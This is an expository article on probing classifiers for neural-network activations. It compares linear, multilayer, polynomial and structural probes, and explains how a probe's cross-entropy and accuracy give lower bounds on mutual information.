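# Non-linear probes and the reading of probe accuracy as mutual information

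## What a probe is and what its score measures

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a vector of numbers called its activations. Any meaning these numbers have comes from training, so a researcher who looks at the thousand or so values that a language model computes for the word "run" cannot see whether they record that "run" is a noun in a given sentence. To find out, the researcher can train a probe, which is a second, usually much smaller model that predicts some property of the input (T) from the activations of one layer (R) while the network's own weights stay fixed. If the probe predicts well on examples it was not trained on, the property can be recovered from the activations.

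Probing developed in research on language. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors, one per word) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Others soon applied the method to translation systems, sentence encoders and image classifiers. It has hardly changed since. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still describes a supervised model fitted to activations paired with property labels.

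### The procedure

Hewitt and Liang (2019) give a much-discussed example in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, from 45 possible tags, using vectors from ELMo, a language model whose vector for each word depends on the whole sentence. Their text was the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences that linguists had annotated by hand.

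The researcher runs the 39,832 training sentences through ELMo, keeps the vector that its first layer produces for each word, and pairs that vector with the tag the annotators gave the word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020), which reused the data, reports 950,028 of these pairs. Training on them changes the probe's weights but not ELMo's. The researcher then runs the probe on sentences it was not trained on and calculates the share of words it tags correctly.

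The main reason to save the activations is speed, since training a probe takes many passes over the same data. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) could run about 100 images a second through their network, but could read saved activations for 6,000 images a second from disk.

Belinkov writes a probe's score as a function of the probe, the probe's dataset, the network and the data that trained the network. A score of 87.8, Belinkov's example, can be judged high or low only by comparison. Researchers have compared such scores with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, with a probe on the same network with random weights, and, as an upper reference point, with a model trained for the task without the restriction to frozen activations. The random network is a more demanding baseline than it sounds, because even random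 layers preserve much of their input in usable form.

A probe also differs in purpose from an ordinary classifier, such as a spam filter, which is meant to be right as often as possible. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes a probe's aim as quantifying how easy the property is to decode. A better score is therefore useful only if it reflects the activations.

### Linear and multilayer probes

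The simplest probe in common use is linear:

softmax(AR + b)

Here A is a matrix with one row per class. Multiplying it by R gives each class a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations, and b adds a constant to each score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A multilayer probe, often called an MLP probe (for multilayer perceptron), puts a hidden layer in between:

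softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁R))

W₁ computes a set of intermediate weighted sums, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₂ scores the classes from the results. (The formula omits the constants, as Hewitt and Liang do, but the probe has them.) Without ReLU, W₂ and W₁ would combine into a single matrix and the probe would be linear. ReLU lets the probe respond to combinations of activations, such as one value being high only when another is low.

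Linear and multilayer probes can differ greatly in size. For a vector of 1,024 activations and 45 tags, a linear probe has 45 × 1,024 weights and 45 constants, or 46,125 parameters. A multilayer probe with 1,000 hidden units, the default width in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, has 1,070,045, about 23 times as many. That count depends mostly on the width of the hidden layer. With 10 hidden units it drops to 10,745, fewer than the linear probe has, so a non-linear probe need not be large.

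A multilayer probe's extra parameters can raise or lower its score. On ELMo's first layer, Hewitt and Liang got 97.2% accuracy from the linear probe and 97.3% from the multilayer one. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports .961 for a linear probe and .969 for a probe with one hidden layer on one layer of a transformer. On a model trained with a different kind of supervision, the linear probe scored higher, .560 against .525. A multilayer probe can represent more functions, but it has to learn the right one from limited data, and it sometimes does worse on held-out examples.

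### Probing a network layer by layer

Alain and Bengio introduced the linear probe in its present form and gave it the name "probe". They fitted separate linear probes at many depths of image classifiers, training each probe to predict the same classes as the network itself. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at different points, which take a reading without disturbing what they measure.

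Alain and Bengio's clearest result concerns ResNet-50, a network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. A probe on the raw input was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first of the network's 16 blocks and fell, with one tiny reversal, to 31% after the last. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel into a single number, so the probe on the input received three numbers and the probe on the last block received 2,048. Some of the fall in error must come from this difference. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six consecutive blocks with 1,024 channels each, where the probes were the same size.

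They gave two reasons for keeping the probe linear. First, the last layer of such a network is itself a linear classifier, so a linear probe at an earlier layer measures how close the activations are to being ready for that final step. Second, fitting a linear classifier with softmax and cross-entropy is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a false optimum, and the score reflects the layer and depends little on chance differences between training runs. Fitting a multilayer probe is not convex, and in 2016 they thought it was too early to use one. Three years later, Hewitt and Liang found that multilayer probes were at least as popular as linear ones.

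Alain and Bengio also probed a small network for handwritten digits before training it. Although its weights were random, the probe's error fell from 8% at the input to 2% at a deeper layer. A drop in probe error across layers therefore does not by itself prove that a network has learned anything.

### Entropy, mutual information and the other quantities

Alain and Bengio turned to probes because of a puzzle about information. A layer computes its activations from the layer before, so it cannot add information about the input, yet the probes did better on deeper layers. Stating the puzzle exactly requires a few definitions. This section uses their example of a detector for lions in photographs of the savannah, since "lion or no lion" is a yes/no property.

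**Entropy**, H(T), is the average uncertainty about T before anyone looks at the activations:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

The sum runs over the possible values of T, and the base-2 logarithm gives H(T) in bits. If half the photographs contain a lion, H(T) is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes/no property. If one in ten does, H(T) falls to 0.469 bits, because "no" is already a good guess.

**Conditional entropy**, H(T | R), is the average uncertainty about T that remains once R is known. Suppose half the photographs contain a lion, and R is a single activation that is high for half of them and low for the rest. A lion appears in nine in ten photographs when the activation is high and one in ten when it is low. Either way, the remaining uncertainty is that of a nine-to-one split, so H(T | R) = 0.469 bits.

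**Mutual information** is the difference between the two:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

In the example, the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. It depends only on the activation R and the property T, not on any probe. It is the amount of information about T that a decoder with unlimited data and computation could extract from R.

**Cross-entropy** is where the probe comes in. For every photograph the probe assigns a probability q to each answer, and the cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q for the answer that turns out to be correct:

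H_q(T | R) = −E[log₂ q(t | r)]

E stands for the average over pairs of label and activation. Researchers estimate it as the mean over held-out examples, and they usually train the probe to minimise the same quantity. In the lion example, a probe that gives the more likely answer a probability of 0.7 has a cross-entropy of 0.9 × 0.515 + 0.1 × 1.737 = 0.637 bits. Voita and Titov interpret this as the number of bits per label needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations and the probe. Cross-entropy reaches its minimum, H(T | R), only when the probe's probabilities equal the true ones, a standard result that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) restate in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Cross-entropy can therefore be used to bound the mutual information from below.

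The **data-processing inequality** covers what happens when something transforms R further. For any function c,

I(T;R) ≥ I(T;c(R))

If a photograph settles whether there is a lion, the input carries the full 1 bit about T. If an activation retains only 0.531 bits, no later layer computed from that activation alone can hold more than 0.531 bits about T, and neither can the output of any probe.

So in ResNet-50 the information about the class cannot have increased from block to block, even though the probes' error fell by two thirds. Alain and Bengio concluded that the layers were making the information easier to use. To illustrate this, they printed a photograph of a lion beside the same image file in hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information as the photograph, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph.

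*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) estimates the entropy of English part-of-speech tags at 3.61 bits. The maximum for its 16 tags is 4 bits. The paper's best multilayer probe trained on BERT, another language model, had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits.

### Accuracy is not cross-entropy

Most probing studies report accuracy, which depends only on which answer got the highest probability, not on how high that probability was. For the lion example, the four probes below all predict "lion" when the activation is high and "no lion" when it is low, and they differ only in confidence.

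| Probability given to the favoured answer | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 90% | 0.637 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.469 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.677 |
| 0.9999 | 90% | 1.329 |

The second probe is calibrated because it assigns probability 0.9 to its answers and is right nine times in ten, so its cross-entropy equals H(T | R). The last probe has a higher cross-entropy than one that ignores the activation and always assigns probability 0.5, which scores exactly 1 bit. This is because the last probe's mistakes, though rare, each add a loss of more than 13 bits.

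Accuracy and cross-entropy do diverge in trained networks. Guo and colleagues followed a 110-layer image classifier through training and found a period when its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its cross-entropy on those images got worse. A common fix is to divide all the scores by one constant before the softmax, with the constant chosen on held-out data. This never changes which class comes first, so accuracy stays the same. Dividing by about 2.1 would turn the third probe in the table into the second. The problem is also less general than it looked in 2017. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that the most recent image models were among the best calibrated. Neither study looked at probes, so anyone who wants to reason in bits has to measure the probe's cross-entropy rather than infer it from accuracy.

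Accuracy is also misleading when labels are unbalanced. If one photograph in ten contains a lion, a probe that always outputs "no lion" has the same 90% accuracy as the probes in the table without extracting anything from the activations.

### Two readings of a high score

Suppose that a probe does well by either measure and clears the baselines. There are still two quite different accounts of why. On one, the network's earlier layers have worked out from the context that "run" is a noun here, and the activations carry the result in a form that the probe only has to pick up. On the other, the activations carry little more than which word it was and which words stood near it, and the probe has learned from its 950,028 labelled examples how to get from there to a part of speech. Held-out sentences do not rule this out, because they consist largely of words that the probe met in training. (Hewitt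 and Liang devised their control tasks, which have random labels, to expose this sort of memorising.)

The second account becomes more plausible as the probe becomes more powerful. If the activations preserve the whole sentence, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn from them anything it could have learned from the sentence. In the blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (2019), Hewitt compares the probed model to a camera. One can train a network to classify the camera's pictures, but nobody concludes from this that the camera has learned to classify. Barez and colleagues distinguish a property that is encoded in the activations from one that is merely computable from them.

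Pimentel and colleagues see a false dichotomy between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the property. They argue that if the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information I(T;R), the two are equivalent, and the best probe is the one that scores highest.

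## What a multilayer probe can read that a linear probe cannot

If the best probe is the one that scores highest, as Pimentel and colleagues argue, researchers have little reason to use only linear probes. Activations can determine a property completely even when no linear probe predicts it reliably. The reason is geometric and can be shown with two activations, since each input can then be plotted as a point on a plane.

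A linear probe computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the activations and assigns the input to the class with the highest score. The difference between two scores is also a weighted sum, so the points where the scores are equal form a flat boundary, which is a line with two activations, a plane with three, and a 999-dimensional surface with a thousand. Because the boundary between each pair of classes is flat, the region that the probe assigns to a class is always a single piece without holes or dents.

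A hidden layer lets the boundary between the classes bend. Each ReLU unit outputs zero on one side of a line, and on the other side its output increases linearly with distance from the line. Within a region that none of these lines crosses, the multilayer probe behaves like a linear one. Crossing a line switches a unit on or off, which changes the probe's effective weights, so the boundary can change direction there.

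### The exclusive-or example

Suppose a network computes two independent bits, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and stores each in its own activation. The property T is the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Together, the two activations determine T, so they carry the full 1 bit of information about it.

A linear probe computes a score w₁a + w₂b + c and answers "1" when the score is positive. To be right on all four points it needs positive scores at (0,1) and (1,0), and scores of zero or less at (0,0) and (1,1). But for any choice of weights

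score(0,1) + score(1,0) = w₁ + w₂ + 2c = score(0,0) + score(1,1)

The left side would have to be positive and the right side zero or negative. A linear probe must therefore misclassify at least one of the four points, which limits its accuracy to 75%. The score a + b − 0.5 reaches this limit, misclassifying only (1,1).

Training does not usually find even that solution. A linear probe minimises cross-entropy by giving both answers a probability of 0.5 on every input, so it gains no information. Lee and Kondor (2026) ran a version of the experiment in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. They randomly mixed two bits into 64 activations and trained probes to tell whether the bits matched. The linear probe was 50.1% accurate, no better than guessing, while a probe that could also use products of activations was 100% accurate.

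Two ReLU units are enough for a multilayer probe to solve the problem:

| a | b | ReLU(a − b) | ReLU(b − a) | Sum | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden layer maps (0,0) and (1,1) to the same point, so a straight line can then separate them from (0,1) and (1,0). A single ReLU unit is not enough, because its output changes in only one direction, and any threshold on it still divides the inputs along a straight line.

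The multilayer probe is now right every time, but the network in this example only stored a and b and never compared them. The probe computes T itself, using the subtraction and the ReLU. If the network had compared a and b and stored the result in a third activation, the multilayer probe would also score 100%, so we cannot tell the two cases apart from its accuracy.

A linear probe does distinguish them, since it succeeds only when the third activation is present. But its result depends on how the researcher defines the label. In the board game Othello, the colour of a disc is the exclusive-or of whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to the player about to move. A network that stored only those two bits would fail a linear test for "black or white" and pass one for "mine or theirs".

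With more hidden units, the boundary can take much more complicated shapes. According to the universal approximation theorem, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can match any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, provided the layer is wide enough. When the input is a single activation, for example, each unit adds a kink to the graph, and a line with enough kinks can closely follow any continuous curve. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist. The layer may have to be enormous, and training on limited data may not find the weights. A probe with 1,000 hidden units is therefore not a universal approximator, but Lee and Kondor's warning that a good score may come from the probe's expressive power matters more as the probe gets wider.

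### Distances, circles and conjunctions

Besides exclusive-or, a linear probe also cannot separate two classes when one surrounds the other. Suppose half the inputs sit at one point and the other half are spread evenly on a circle around it. Any line that misses the centre leaves more than half the circle on the centre's side, so a linear probe can approach 75% accuracy but never reach it. The squared distance from the centre separates the classes perfectly. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) reports an encoding of this type in ELMo and BERT. After a suitable linear transformation, the squared length of a word's vector approximates the word's depth in the sentence's parse tree, the diagram of which words depend on which.

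Language models also place some properties on a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and evidence that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to count forward in days or months. A linear probe with seven classes can still identify the day, because a straight line can separate any one day on the circle from the other six.

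A linear probe can fail when labels alternate around the circle of days, because a line crosses a circle at most twice and so can separate only one unbroken stretch from the rest. Such a line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days, but if the label is "Monday, Wednesday or Friday", a linear probe confined to the plane of the circle would get at most five of the seven days right. A linear probe on the full activations might do better, because the days may also differ in directions outside that plane.

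Lee and Kondor tested the extreme case by placing 2N points on a circle with alternating labels. With four points, this is the exclusive-or square again. A polynomial of degree N can change sign at most 2N times around the circle, so 2N alternating labels require degree N. For every N from 2 to 8, polynomials of degree N − 1 performed at chance and could not fit the training points, while those of degree N classified at least 98.5% of new points correctly.

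A probe that outputs an angle can return any position on the circle, including positions between two days. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* concludes that the circles respect a continuous notion of time, which would make those in-between positions meaningful. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this for weekdays in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that combined a day with a clock time, and found that the time moved the day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much. Almost all the variation with the hour (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle. They also moved the activation around the circle in equal steps, and found that activations in later layers changed little near each day and quickly between days. On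 this evidence, the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, and only the probe computes an angle halfway between Monday and Tuesday.

A linear probe can read "a and b" if a and b are clean bits, because a + b − 1.5 is positive only when both are 1, so this conjunction doesn't require a multilayer probe. A linear probe can fail when the property joins several conjunctions with "or", and it does fail on exclusive-or, which is "a and not b, or b and not a".

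Lee and Kondor tested which logical combinations of three claims need a non-linear probe in Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, open language models with roughly 160 and 410 million parameters. They used sentences stating whether each of A, B and C was true, trained a linear probe for each claim, and then fitted polynomials of increasing degree to predict each combination from the three probes' scores. "A and B", "A, B and C" and "at least two of the three" needed only degree 1. Exclusive-or needed degree 2, and parity (whether an odd number of the three are true) needed degree 3. The pattern was the same at all six layers they tested in each model. However, the linear probes had already recovered A, B and C perfectly, so the result follows almost from algebra alone and does not show whether either model computes parity.

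A non-linear probe can detect a conjunction slightly better when the features are less clean. Lee and Kondor combined the scores of linear probes for part of speech, number and grammatical role to identify singular nouns acting as subjects. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance). Across three Pythia models, a linear combination of the scores reached 0.956 to 0.973 and a quadratic one reached 0.976 to 0.987.

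Properties with the form of exclusive-or come up in practice. One of Lee and Kondor's examples is whether a chatbot has mishandled a request, either by complying with a harmful one or by refusing a harmless one. A linear combination of a score for the prompt's risk and a score for refusal had an AUROC of 0.906, and a quadratic combination had 0.974.

### The structural probe for syntax

Some probes are non-linear only in a way that the researcher fixes in advance. The best known is Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which tests whether the activations contain a sentence's whole parse tree. Because a classifier can't assign a tree to a word as a label, they represented the tree by the distance between each pair of words, which is the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link from "was", and "store" is four links from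 "was". *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) proves that these distances determine the whole tree except for the direction of its links, since words at distance 1 must be neighbours in the tree.

For two words with activations Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the probe predicts the distance

D = ‖B(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)‖²

The probe subtracts one word's vector from the other's, multiplies the result by a matrix B, then squares the entries and adds them up to get a distance D. Training adjusts B so that D comes as close as possible to the true number of links between the two words, over all pairs of words in sentences that linguists have parsed. To recover a tree for a new sentence, the researcher computes D for every pair and takes the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The usual score is the share of true links that this tree contains.

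B is linear, but D is a quadratic function of the activations because it is a sum of their products. The squaring is fixed, so training can only choose which directions in the activations count towards the distance. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) still uses the probe and follows Hewitt and Manning in giving B 64 rows, which means 65,536 weights for a vector of 1,024 activations.

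Hewitt and Manning found a suitable B for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines. One baseline was ELMo's input layer, where a word's vector does not depend on the rest of the sentence. Hewitt notes in his blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* that the probe cannot learn to parse from these vectors. An ordinary parser can learn a good deal of syntax from the words alone, so this failure suggests that the structural probe does little parsing of its own and that its success on higher layers reflects work the network has done.

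The restriction also has a drawback. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that squared distances cannot simultaneously represent whether two words are linked, what type of link it is, and which word depends on the other.

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, asked whether a more flexible distance would find more syntax. A multilayer probe would have had many more parameters, which makes for an unfair comparison, so they used kernels, functions that measure distance in a transformed space without having to construct that space. Their most successful version, the radial-basis function (RBF) kernel, replaces D with

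2 − 2 exp(−D / 2σ²)

Here σ is a constant and the probe still learns only B, so the number of parameters stays the same. The probes were trained on activations from multilingual BERT, with up to 12,000 sentences per language. The table gives the percentage of links recovered.

| Language | Original probe | Polynomial kernel | RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 50.1 | 61.0 |
| English | 58.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
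| Finnish | 59.9 | 57.1 | 63.1 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 67.6 | 71.9 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 54.4 | 57.0 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 55.3 | 61.7 |

White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly. They suggest that the RBF kernel does well because it resembles the formula BERT's attention mechanism uses to compare words.

The RBF probe's better trees must come from how training selects the matrix B, not from an ability to read trees that the original probe cannot. For a given B, the RBF distance rises whenever the original distance D rises, so both distances rank pairs of words in the same order. The minimum spanning tree depends only on that order, so the original probe would recover the same tree with the same B. According to White and colleagues, the trees probably improve because the RBF distance levels off for words that are far apart, so training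 concentrates on close pairs, which determine the tree's links. Consistent with this, the RBF probe was worse than the original at ranking the distances between all pairs of words in English, Finnish and Korean.

### Which probes survive a change of coordinates

Hewitt and Manning chose squared distances partly because they worked better in practice. Lee and Kondor tried instead to derive the choice of probe from a principle. They consider two language models that give identical outputs for every input. Any property that can be read from one model's behaviour can also be read from the other's, so a sensible family of probes should not detect it in only one of them. Which families meet this condition depends on how much the two models' activations can differ.

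At the final layer the answer is exact. A language model multiplies its last vector of activations, R, by a readout matrix Λ to get a score for every word in its vocabulary. If both models have d activations at that point and produce the same scores, then for every input x

Λ₁R₁(x) = Λ₂R₂(x)

Choose d words whose rows in the readout matrices are linearly independent, and call the square matrices made of those rows M₁ and M₂. The equation still holds for these rows, and M₂ has an inverse, so

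R₂(x) = M₂⁻¹M₁R₁(x)

The same matrix converts the first model's activations into the second's for every input. If the readout also adds a constant to each score, the conversion may be affine, meaning that it may include a constant shift. Under slightly stronger assumptions, the models need only give identical probabilities, not identical scores. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, and subtracting one word's score from the others removes that amount.

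The proof assumes that the activations, taken over all inputs, span all d dimensions and that both readout matrices have rank d, so every direction is used and affects the readout. Lee and Kondor also prove that when two models' outputs nearly agree, a linear map approximately matches their activations, though the error can be large if some direction has little effect on the readout.

Linear probes pass the test, because a weighted sum of activations is still a weighted sum (plus a constant) after an affine map. A probe limited to a short list of products fails, because replacing x₁ with x₁ + x₂ turns the single term x₁² into x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², and the two new terms may not be on the list.

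Lee and Kondor add a second requirement to keep the probe simple. Every probe in the family must be a weighted sum of functions from one finite list, and every such sum must belong to the family. They prove that, apart from the family that always outputs zero, the only families meeting both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the degree 1 case.

The case of a single activation x shows why. If the family contains f(x), it must also contain every shifted copy f(x + a). Derivatives are limits of scaled differences between shifted copies, so the family also contains f's derivatives of every order. Only finitely many of these can be linearly independent, because the family is built from a finite list of functions. So f must satisfy a linear differential equation with constant coefficients, whose solutions are built from polynomials, exponentials, sines and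 cosines.

The family must also contain every stretched copy f(tx). Stretching eˣ gives a new, independent function for each value of t, so no finite list of functions can span them all. The same is true of sines and cosines. Stretching x² only gives a multiple of x², so polynomials are still allowed. With several activations, mixing the coordinates in one term of the highest degree produces all the other terms of that degree, and differentiating produces the terms of lower degree.

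Multilayer probes fail only the theorem's second requirement, that the sum of two probes in a class also belong to that class. A probe with 1,000 hidden units can absorb any affine change of coordinates into its first layer, but the sum of two such probes generally needs 2,000 units. The theorem therefore supports polynomials only if one accepts its definition of a simple probe. In practice, training may make multilayer probes less stable under changes of coordinates than they are in theory. Lee and Kondor retrained several types of probe on Pythia-70m after each of 20 random changes of coordinates. The standard deviation of the AUROC was 0.188 for a small multilayer probe and 0.001 for a restricted quadratic probe.

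That restricted probe multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs and adds a linear term. It can separate the two exclusive-or classes exactly, because (a − ½)(b − ½) is positive when bits a and b match and negative when they differ. It also has far fewer coefficients than a full quadratic probe, which has 525,825 for 1,024 activations.

Lee and Kondor's main test uses agreement between subject and verb, as in "the dog barks" and "the dogs bark". The two agree when both are singular or both are plural, which is the exclusive-or problem with the labels reversed. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical features such as number, tense and part of speech, and applied each one to both the subject and the verb. A final probe, or head, then predicted agreement from the resulting 60 scores. The table gives the head's AUROC.

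| Model | Linear head | Full quadratic head | Restricted quadratic head | Gain over linear (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 |

The linear head does better than chance, which it could not do if the four combinations were equally likely. Singular forms may be more common, which would make two singulars a good sign of a match. The full quadratic head can represent everything the restricted one can, but it overfitted, with an AUROC of at least 0.995 on its training data.

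These gains do not test the argument about coordinates, because the theorem is about the final readout layer, and Lee and Kondor took the Pythia activations from layers no more than two thirds of the way through each model. They acknowledge that middle layers may have different symmetries, which could justify other families of probes.

Lee and Kondor always took the subject from one sentence and the verb from another, so that the head could not exploit the fact that two words came from the same sentence. The models had therefore never processed the two words together and could not have compared them. They had stored the grammatical number of each word, and the head did all of the comparing. The gains therefore do not show that the models had worked out subject-verb agreement.

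## Why probe accuracy is read as mutual information

Mutual information, I(T;R), assumes an unlimited decoder, so it doesn't matter for an estimate of it that the head did all of the comparing in Lee and Kondor's agreement test. However, researchers only have trained probes, and Pimentel and colleagues' argument depends on an inequality that relates a probe's cross-entropy to I(T;R).

### From cross-entropy to a lower bound

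Calculating I(T;R) directly would require the true probability p(t | r) of each label given each vector of activations, which nobody knows. The probe supplies an estimate of it, q(t | r). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far such an estimate is from the truth:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log₂ [p(t) / q(t)]

The KL divergence is the average number of extra bits of surprise from using q when the labels follow p. In the lion example, a lion appears in nine of ten photographs when the activation is high. If a probe gives "lion" a probability of 0.7 for those photographs, the KL divergence is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.3) = 0.168 bits.

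The KL divergence is never negative. The proof uses the fact that ln x is at most x − 1 for every positive x:

Σ p(t) ln [q(t) / p(t)] ≤ Σ p(t) [q(t) / p(t) − 1] = Σ q(t) − Σ p(t) = 0

The left side is the negative of the KL divergence, measured in nats. Since ln x equals x − 1 only at x = 1, the divergence is zero only when q matches p for every label.

To bring the KL divergence into the probe's cross-entropy, multiply and divide by p(t | r) inside the logarithm:

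H_q(T | R) = −E[log₂ q(t | r)]

= −E[log₂ p(t | r)] + E[log₂ (p(t | r) / q(t | r))]

= H(T | R) + E[KL(p(· | r) ‖ q(· | r))]

The cross-entropy is therefore the uncertainty that R really leaves about T plus a penalty for the probe's errors, averaged over activations. The penalty cannot be negative, so the cross-entropy is at least H(T | R). Subtracting both from H(T) gives the bound:

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

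Researchers call this a variational lower bound because they vary q to approach the unknown quantity. The gap between the two sides is exactly the average KL divergence. The table shows the bound for the four lion probes, for which the true mutual information is 0.531 bits.

| Probability given to the favoured answer | Cross-entropy (bits) | Average KL divergence | Lower bound on I(T;R) |
|---|---|---|---|
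| 0.7 | 0.637 | 0.168 | 0.363 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.531 |
| 0.99 | 0.677 | 0.208 | 0.323 |
| 0.9999 | 1.329 | 0.860 | −0.329 |

The negative value in the last row is still a correct lower bound, but a useless one, since mutual information is never below zero.

### Why the best probe gives the best estimate

Every probe gives a valid lower bound on I(T;R), so the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest one. The derivation does not depend on the probe's size or shape. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) notes that the relationship between the activations and the property can be arbitrarily complex without directly affecting the conditional entropy. In the exclusive-or example, the activations carry 1 bit about T, but the best lower bound from a linear probe is 0 bits, while a probe with two ReLU units can give a bound of nearly 1 bit.

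This is why Pimentel and colleagues reject the usual advice to prefer simple probes. Their heading for the argument is "Bigger Probes are Better", though strictly the argument favours the probe that performs best. If a large probe does worse on new examples than a small one, it gives a looser bound, and the researcher should use the small one.

Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, further argue that if the bound permits any probe, the probe can be the rest of the network. For example, a researcher can freeze the activations at layer 6 and retrain all later layers to predict T from them, which amounts to ordinary fine-tuning. They compared this approach with a linear probe and a multilayer probe of 1,000 hidden units on XLS-R, a speech model with 24 layers and 300 million parameters. The task was to identify which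 of 76 words a short recording contained, using speech in six languages.

The estimates of mutual information rose with the capacity of the probe, from linear to multilayer to fine-tuned. The linear probe's estimate was highest in the middle layers. The true information cannot rise from one layer to the next, so that peak must come from the linear probe's limits. Choi and colleagues conclude from the higher estimates from fine-tuning that later layers still hold information about the word, in a form that the linear probe misses. In the earlier layers, fine-tuning gave slightly lower accuracy than the linear probe but a higher estimate of mutual information, so which probe is best can depend on the measure. Cross-entropy is the appropriate measure for a bound on mutual information.

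### From the property to the input

The same bound limits how little the activations can know about the input X. The network computes R from X alone, so once X is fixed, R is fixed too and T can add nothing: I(T;R | X) = 0. The chain rule for mutual information lets us split the information that X and T together give about R in two ways:

I(X;R) + I(T;R | X) = I(T;R) + I(X;R | T)

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right is not negative, so I(T;R) is at most I(X;R). Together with the probe's bound, this gives

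H(T) − H_q(T | R) ≤ I(T;R) ≤ I(X;R)

The chain holds even if T is not a function of X, for example because annotators drew on knowledge that is not in the sentence. The chain implies that I(T;R) is at most I(T;X), so BERT's vectors cannot hold more information about parts of speech than the sentence does.

A probe can therefore give a lower bound on how much information the activations carry about the input, but that bound cannot exceed H(T) bits. A perfect probe for a balanced yes/no property gives a bound of one bit, even if the input is a photograph that takes millions of bits to store. Pimentel and colleagues' English probe on BERT gives a bound of 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits about the input sentence, and the maximum for any probe of those tags is 3.61 bits.

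Probing for several properties can reveal more information in the activations than probing for one. If ten balanced yes/no properties are independent of one another and probes read all of them perfectly, the activations must carry at least ten bits about the input. The bits can't simply be added for overlapping properties such as "is a noun" and "is a verb", because knowing whether a word is a noun gives some information about whether it is a verb.

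By contrast, a probe that performs at chance does not show that I(T;R) is zero, as the linear probe on exclusive-or demonstrates. It shows even less about I(X;R).

### From accuracy to bits

Choi and colleagues derive the range of cross-entropies that a given accuracy allows. When a probe is wrong, it has given the true label a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss on that example is at least 1 bit. When it is correct among C classes, the loss is at most log₂ C bits, because the favoured label has a probability of at least 1/C. The loss on a mistake has no upper limit unless the probabilities have a minimum. For a yes/no probe with 90% accuracy that never gives either answer a probability below 0.0001, the cross-entropy could be anywhere from 0.1 to 2.2 bits.

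Accuracy still gives a bound on the mutual information itself, through an inequality that Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s. Suppose a probe guesses one of K labels and is wrong a fraction e of the time. Someone who has its guess and wants the true label can proceed in two steps. They first find out whether the guess is right, which takes on average at most

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

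bits. If it is wrong, they find out which of the other K − 1 labels is correct, which takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits and is necessary only a fraction e of the time. The probe derives its guess from R, so R leaves no more uncertainty than the guess does:

H(T | R) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − h(e) − e log₂(K − 1)

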